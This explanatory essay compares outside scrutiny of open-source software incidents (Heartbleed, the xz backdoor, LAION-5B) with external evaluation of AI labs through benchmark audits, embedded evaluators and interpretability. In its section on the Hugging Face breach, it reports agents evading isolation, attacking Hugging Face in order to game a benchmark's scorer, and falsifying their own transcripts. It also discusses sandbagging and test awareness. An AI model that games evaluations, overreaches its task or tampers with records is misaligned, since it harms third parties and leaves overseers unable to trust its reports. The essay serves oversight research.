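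OpenSSL had been through one demanding outside examination. An account of the project at dotat.at describes how Marquess and the developer Stephen Henson tried to get one component validated for use by the US government. They began in 2003, the official money ran out after six months, and in 2006 they learned that the code needed more work. Heartbleed was in a different part of the program, which the project added years later. A customer who knew only that OpenSSL had passed a government test could easily have assumed that the test covered the whole program.

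In spring 2014, researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon, whose jobs included looking for vulnerabilities, found the flaw independently. They found it early by OpenSSL's standards, since its known flaws lasted about seven years on average. Raymond's claim depends on many people reading the code, but few of OpenSSL's enormous number of users did.

Openness did help once someone had found the flaw. LinuxInsider notes that the project quickly published a fix and that the programmer responsible, Robin Seggelmann, apologised publicly. It adds that commercial vendors often leave flaws unfixed until researchers disclose them.

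### The xz backdoor

Most Linux systems include xz Utils. On 29 March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund told a security mailing list that it contained a backdoor, which could have compromised remote logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he says that for several weeks he had noticed logins on a test system using too much processor time and a memory-checking tool reporting errors. He first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy of xz in Debian, the version of Linux he was using, but then traced the problem to the xz project itself.

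The two affected releases had come out in late February and on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), and anyone could have inspected them. OSnews reported that a regular contributor had added the backdoor. After more than two years of useful work, this person was a trusted member of the project with the right to publish releases. Open-source projects guard against bad contributions mainly by having a trusted member review them, so the project's defences were weak against an attacker who was one.

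Part of the backdoor also appeared only in the packaged releases that users install, so someone who carefully read the public repository could still have missed it. Reviewers needed to check that the package matched the repository, but nobody on the small volunteer project was responsible for doing so.

OSnews says the backdoor was discovered "more or less by accident". Freund, who was not reviewing xz, noticed slow logins and then used his access to the code to find the cause. If the program had been closed, he could still have complained about the slow logins, but explaining them would have been much harder. If the backdoor had used less processor time, he might not have noticed a problem at all.

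A full account of what the releases did would have exposed the backdoor, because part of what they did had no honest purpose. But reviewers could have been sure of finding it only by accounting for everything in the package, and the same is true of a search for harmful mechanisms in a neural network. A password lock in a language model also may not cause a slowdown like the one Freund noticed.

### Abuse images in a public dataset

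The nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, an index of some 5.8 billion web images, each with a link and a caption. Developers used it to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

Published counts of the child abuse images in LAION-5B differ. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentions hundreds of known images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* (2024) gives more than 3,000 suspected instances and 1,008 confirmed ones. David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, gives at least 1,679. The true number is probably higher than any of these because the researchers checked only a subset of the files, as SiliconANGLE's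 *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes.

Anyone could download the index, but hardly anyone could have found the images by browsing. If there were 1,008 of them, about one link in 5.8 million led to one. Someone who opened a random link every second, day and night, would need about two months on average to reach the first. Keeping a copy as evidence could also break the law.

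David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, used hashing for his report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). A program computes a short fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Hashing misses any abuse image that is not yet in a database, so it can't prove that a dataset is clean. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel describes a background in child safety and in building tools to analyse social media. Few of the people who trained models on LAION-5B would have had that experience.

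According to an article in the AI Incident Database, someone had posted a public report in August 2022 on Hugging Face, the website that hosted the index, about an entry that seemed to be related to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had noticed this exchange, tipped off Thiel about a link whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation. The Observatory began its search in September 2023, thirteen months after the first report.

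Openness is supposed to produce reports like that first one, in which a stranger saw something wrong and posted about it publicly. LAION's engineers treated it as one bad link, and nobody seems to have asked how many more there were until an outsider with the right tools took an interest. Thiel partly blamed competition between developers, telling a reporter that many generative AI projects had been "effectively rushed to market" (Fortune, 2023).

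Understanding Stable Diffusion better would probably not have exposed the links. The Observatory and Thorn, a child safety group, had already found that people could make realistic abuse imagery with open image generators. But a generator can combine what it has learned from different pictures, so its output doesn't prove what was in its training data. The direct evidence was in the index, which could be checked without any knowledge of neural networks.

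LAION took LAION-5B down when Thiel's findings came out, and published a cleaned version in 2024 after removing thousands of links. This did not affect copies that people had already downloaded or the models they had trained. Still, Thiel could search LAION-5B without anyone's permission. Companies that train on private collections of web images may have some of the same material, but outsiders can't search those collections to check.

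### A coding benchmark with wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can repair real software. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a program's code and a description of a fault, and hidden tests then check whether the repair works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, with three people independently reviewing each one, and removed those that seemed unfair. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, which OpenAI tracks as part of its safety framework.

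*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that many unfair problems had survived this review. The company's auditors took 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. The tests for one problem required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

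Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may include more faulty ones. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures. This flaw makes a model look less capable than it is, as sandbagging does, but the model does not cause it.

The other flaw, which pushed scores up, is that the problems come from public repositories that developers also use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the problems, over as many as 15 turns per problem. Each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

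Outsiders had examined this benchmark, starting soon after its release. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) checked repairs by one early AI system and found that 12.5% of those that had passed in SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Other repairs were suspicious for reasons such as the problem description containing the solution. Excluding all the suspicious repairs lowered the system's success rate from 22.4% to 10.0%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traced wrong passes to the benchmark running only a few test files, which lets through repairs that break something elsewhere in the program. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing repairs were incorrect.

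These researchers mainly found tests that were too lenient, whereas Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked for tests that were too strict. They started from 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 to be invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which they called "relatively low". They also warned that models had very likely trained on the answers.

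Outsiders had publicly described both of the problems that OpenAI later reported, but they had underestimated how common the faulty tests were. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of the hard problems they examined, and OpenAI's reviewers rejected 59.4% of theirs. The two groups chose their problems differently and may have had different standards, although Brand and Denain were trying to be strict. OpenAI's greater effort probably mattered too. It writes that catching the faults took several extensive labelling campaigns, and it could pay for six engineers per problem. The most thorough check came from the organisation that had published the benchmark. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

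To find a faulty test, a reviewer has to understand the test and the program, but not the model. But whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it depends on what happened inside the model. OpenAI got a partial answer from GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one problem, where the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. A reliable way to tell memory from reasoning in a model's activations could have answered the question much earlier. Brand and Denain could only infer the risk of memorization from the fact that the answers were on the web.

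OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks that the best model passed must make up at least 10% of all the public tasks. This is possible because some of the tests accept incomplete work.

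The second audit relied more on AI. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents then investigated by running the tests and reading the surrounding code. After a researcher reviewed the agents' findings, 200 tasks counted as broken. Human engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. OpenAI expects AI to make this kind of check much cheaper, as it has done for finding software flaws.

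Most published test results get far less attention. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where two or more organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Readers usually can't find out why, because 96.5% of the results lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

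### How many open-weight models has anyone examined?

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, of which 97,940 had more than 100 downloads. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these models, or even of the most popular ones, have had an independent safety evaluation. Many are modified copies of other models, so expecting a separate evaluation of each would be unreasonable. But evaluating the original doesn't establish how a copy behaves, because a little fine-tuning can change its behavior.

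*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting the open systems that nobody examined. It proposes four practices for evaluating models whose weights are public, because developers designed most existing practices for models that stay on a company's servers. Of the 37 families of open-weight models it reviewed, released between January 2025 and April 2026, one met all four standards and most met none. These figures describe how well the models were evaluated but don't show who evaluated them, so a family that met none of the standards could still have had some outside testing.

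Other studies have examined what developers write about their own models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the model cards, or descriptive pages, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 75.2% had something specifically about safety. But these safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it. Of the 100 model cards examined in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

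Chae and colleagues found that popular models were not documented more fully than others, although one might expect them to be if popularity brought scrutiny. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how often a model card used words related to safety and governance. The use of these words depended instead on which company had made the model. Google's and Meta's cards used many of them, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

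Developers also leave out safeguards that matter especially for open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed models from ten leading developers. Six reported filtering or selecting their training data, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, although anyone who downloads a model can try to fine-tune its safeguards away. The developers may have done more than they reported.

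The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on risk assessment, which covers their own testing and the testing they allow outsiders to do. In July 2026 its seven reviewers gave an F to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, and a D+ to Meta, all of which have released open-weight models. The highest grade any company received was a C+.

Outsiders do examine some open-weight models quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, finished its assessment on 8 July. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In August the nonprofit SaferAI published another evaluation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that, in this evaluation, the model trailed its closed rivals by much more on safety than on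 ability. Neither group needed Z.ai's permission to test the model.

GLM-5.2 was an obvious choice because it was so capable. Attention to AI models seems to be about as uneven as attention to open-source software. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a public collection of more than 200,000 test results, 23 of the 24 most often evaluated systems come from five companies. Even for the leading models, developers do much of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 reports on advanced models, both open and closed, and found that 68% were the developers' own. Some outside evaluators received money from the companies whose models they helped evaluate.

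When an evaluation finds a flaw in one model, users of related models may also not learn that it affects them. After Heartbleed, an administrator could look up which version of OpenSSL a server was running and install the repair. By contrast, Chae and colleagues point out that model cards rarely disclose in any standard way whether a developer trained a model on another model's output. Someone who reads about a flaw in one model may be unable to tell whether their own model inherited it.

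## What happened when outsiders were let into AI companies

Unlike Z.ai, Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private, so outsiders who want more access than customers get need the company's permission and must accept its terms. Until recently, those terms usually allowed only brief testing of a nearly finished model. In autumn 2026, both agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies.

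### Access without publication

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back or stop people from trying to remove the safeguards. But if it publishes nothing, outsiders have to trust its claims about what the model can do. To avoid both problems, Toby Shevlane proposed in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers keep a model on their own computers and let people use it through an interface, which limits what they can do and stops them from copying or altering it. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 this way since 2020. Shevlane was mainly thinking of ordinary users, but evaluators can work this way too if the company gives them more access than its customers get.

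The simplest form of structured access is to give evaluators the same interface customers use. This gives them only black-box access, so they can't confirm that the company is still running the same model as last week. Safeguards also hinder testing. If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, a tester learns little about what information the model contains.

Companies can remove some of these obstacles for selected testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside organisations early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards, and letting several of them read its chain of thought. They still could not see most of what surrounded the model, such as its training data. Some tests are also too expensive for outsiders to run. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous a malicious user could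 make it. The company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations have the equipment. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, but they relied on OpenAI's own runs.

De facto white-box access, which lets evaluators run any procedure on the model, can greatly affect what they detect, as Goyal and colleagues found with lie detection. But evaluators can't keep a copy of the model, so other researchers can't repeat their work. The weights also contain no record of how the company uses the model.

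Embedded evaluators can also read internal documents and question staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for such access. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

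In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that give a rough way to grade such arrangements. The first three differ mainly in how long auditors spend and how deeply they study the model's internals. At the fourth, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. None of the schemes that began in autumn 2026 reaches the fourth level, because they all depend on the company supplying honest records.

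### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who included Casper and Brundage, set five conditions:

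1. Evaluators control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. The company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security and intellectual property.
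4. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) writes in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team can. This access comes close to the Forum's fifth condition. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access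 and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
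| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can't freely publish what staff tell it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
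| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

News coverage of Anthropic's scheme, such as Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, led with the absence of a veto. OpenAI has also loosened its terms. In 2025 it reviewed and approved outside testers' publications, and sample contracts made even their own terms confidential. Its evaluators can now describe the terms they work under. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and considers them essential.

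Payment varies too. METR's policy is to take no money from companies for independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is also working unpaid, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results. In its letter, the Forum objects to payment that depends on findings and to other significant business between assessor and company, so it would allow OpenAI's offer.

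Goodfire's role is harder to call external scrutiny. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says its assignment looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to improve their models. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assignment focuses more on interpretability than those of the other three organisations, so the deepest look at OpenAI's models may mostly benefit OpenAI.

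### The distance from "employee-like"

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI also had to approve individual staff members, and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Restrictions on talking to employees may matter more than restrictions on documents. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to tell them that a team had skipped a safety test would probably hesitate. Even if the employee did talk to them, Apollo could publish what it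 learned only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

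The dispute sharpened in December, within three weeks of the announcement. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to examine four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when staff use models internally, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. Records from that part of training could help answer the first question but would provide little evidence about subversion during internal use. OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

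Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the scope, and they know about the disagreement only because Apollo had the right to discuss its terms. Under the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2025 sample contracts, an evaluator in the same position might have had to finish a narrow study and keep quiet about what was missing.

### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

Before the new schemes started, OpenAI let a few outsiders investigate the most serious known failure of its agents. In July 2026 it had run many agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

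OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and answered seven agreed questions, including what happened and in what order, how the agents worked together and why they joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

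The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They already knew how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag in an unintended way.

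This belief led many of them to study how to alter the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had managed to falsify something, though only on a small scale. The systems under investigation had themselves edited some of the records, which is what investigators of a human company worry managers might do.

Returning to OpenAI changed what the researchers understood. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about how it had built the first dataset, and then again to give them a broader set of transcripts. On the first visit they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that organised much of the work. If they had not returned, they might have misdescribed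 how hundreds of agents coordinated.

The data were also far too large for three people to read in six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. If they had divided the transcripts among themselves and read for eight hours a day, they would have had under seven minutes for each one. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

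OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. METR says the official scope began on 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts its team read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded similar incidents earlier in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the researchers' 91-page report. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and were not asked to check it.

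A month before, METR had set out what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the proposals. Outsiders should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, they could also remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. The August inquiry did some of this. The researchers ran experiments, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and staff answered their questions. But because training was out of scope, they could describe what the agents did but couldn't explain how the agents had come to behave that way.

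Interpretability might help with that explanation. The researchers relied on the agents' written reasoning. Some agents wrote that the attack went beyond their task, but joined it anyway. Evidence from inside the model could show whether this reasoning reflected what drove their behaviour. But much of what went wrong was outside any model. The agents could find each other because they shared a store of software packages that didn't keep its users' activity separate, and studying one model's weights would not have revealed this.

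### Checking what a company says about itself

METR has also examined companies' own risk reports. In early 2026, it ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the dangers of AI agents working inside those companies. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

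In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had made, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Some of its evidence came from a survey of how people at Anthropic used its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

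METR agreed with Anthropic's claim but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. METR was persuaded that the risk was very low by its own tests of the model and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reader who saw only the conclusion of the risk report would not have known that the evidence for it was inadequate. Interpretability research on Claude could not have found the miscounted answer, because the mistake was in Anthropic's report.

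METR also said in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a criticism that now looks important. In November, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a review published the same day, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

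The most direct evidence of whether AI is speeding up a company's research is inside the company, in what its staff and models do each day. Outsiders can otherwise guess from the models the company releases. METR and Redwood researchers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, a finding that is likewise more about the company's practice than about any one model.

### What readers have to take on trust

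Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has doubled its pace, a detailed account of how could help its rivals do the same, and people who worry about the speed of AI development should not want that. But a company would also want to withhold such an account for commercial reasons, and readers can't separate the two motives without seeing the evidence. Anthropic has given similar reasons for relying on evaluators. It says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially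 sensitive.

METR's agreement let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This lets readers see roughly how much they are taking on trust, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Nobody outside can check METR's estimate the way anyone with a large enough computer can check Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A second reader would be most useful when evidence is ambiguous, since two competent people could disagree about it, as the NeurIPS committees did about papers. Under the Forum's second condition,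 a second organisation could study the same confidential evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

Redactions were lighter in the Hugging Face inquiry. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

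Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results, so the public won't learn from Transluce if that model behaves worse than the released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. The committee could act on them, but the public would then have to trust a second body without seeing its evidence.

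### Access, evidence and independence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its main objection in its title, and the Hugging Face inquiry illustrates it. The researchers had over a thousand transcripts but too little time to read them, and some contained falsehoods. An evaluator working inside a company establishes nothing until they test a specific claim by a method that could show it to be false. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's scheme that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

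The objection applies to how people use the word "embedded", but it doesn't justify less access. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because it had more to work from than the published report. An announcement of new access should therefore raise confidence very little, but a report that found a company's evidence inadequate should raise confidence in the evaluator rather more.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that more evidence would solve the problem. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is not independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR would probably have to withdraw, Gyges argues, if it were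 bound by the rules for accountants. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on authority, because Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

METR's published findings suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees. In May it found one company's evidence inadequate, and in November it judged another of that company's reports too optimistic. METR doesn't need the companies' fees, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it does need their cooperation. In the Hugging Face report, METR says the researchers knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell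 which sentences would have been harsher without that concern.

The shortage of evaluators makes this dependence worse. METR works inside Anthropic and has reviewed its risk reports. It also has an agreement with OpenAI and led the inquiry into OpenAI's agents. If METR's researchers share a blind spot, the assessments of both companies will have it. A dispute that shut METR out of one company would also remove a large part of the outside scrutiny that company gets. OpenAI has rules on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, but such rules shrink the pool of evaluators further when most people with the right skills have worked for AI companies or have friends there.

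More evaluators would also mean more people with access to secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company deciding whether to admit a dozen small organisations could reasonably ask how each would protect an unreleased model, and may prefer to have outsiders work on its own premises and devices, as OpenAI does.

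### From invitation to legal duty

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* considered the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and blamed OpenAI for them rather than the researchers. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require companies to grant both after sufficiently severe incidents.

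Current law provides for only some outside scrutiny of AI companies. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the first US state law to require independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, which will be annual from 2028. In the European Union, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

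These powers would address Gyges's complaint about authority, since a company can't dismiss the Commission for an unwelcome finding. They do less about the shortage of auditors, because annual audits of every large developer will need many more people than the few small teams now at work. Those auditors will also need enough time inside each company to catch their own mistakes, such as taking an agent's name for a stage in a project.

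## What looking inside released models has shown

A company's researchers can study a model's activations before its release, which few outside evaluators can do. Anthropic has reported doing this with several of its Claude models. Unlike the models in the auditing games, these had no deliberately planted faults, so nobody can say what share of their real faults the researchers found.

### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubts

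In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei called interpretability urgent and presented it as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful AI. The usual argument for this view is that a deceptive model can write whatever its examiners want to read, but could not easily fake the computations that produce the writing.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who used to accept this argument, criticised it in May 2025. He agreed that a capable model could fool people who see only its behaviour, but he thought people who made the argument held outside testing to a far higher standard than interpretability. In his view, interpretability has equally serious problems, including the errors its best tools make when they reconstruct activations. It is also extremely hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, and nobody knows whether researchers would have to understand 90% of the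 model or 99.99% to be sure.

One answer is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understand 99.9% of it and that part can still do useful work, nobody has to trust the other 0.1%. But at the time, one researcher knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20% to 50% of the part of a model it addressed, and those parts were tiny.

Nanda concluded that neither approach would be highly reliable against AI far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wanted interpretability as one of several layers of protection, because it may catch faults that outside tests miss. The earlier arithmetic about reviewers supports this, since adding one reviewer with different methods helped much more than adding ten extra reviewers of the same kind.

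Nanda found several outside methods promising, including reading a model's chain of thought, editing it so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, and questioning many copies of a model to see whether their answers conflict. These methods may work less well on commercial models than in auditing games, because developers train commercial models heavily to sound friendly and honest, while researchers do much less of this with the models they build for games.

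### Signs of test awareness inside Claude

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the early cards to include evidence from a model's internals. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a broad assessment of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

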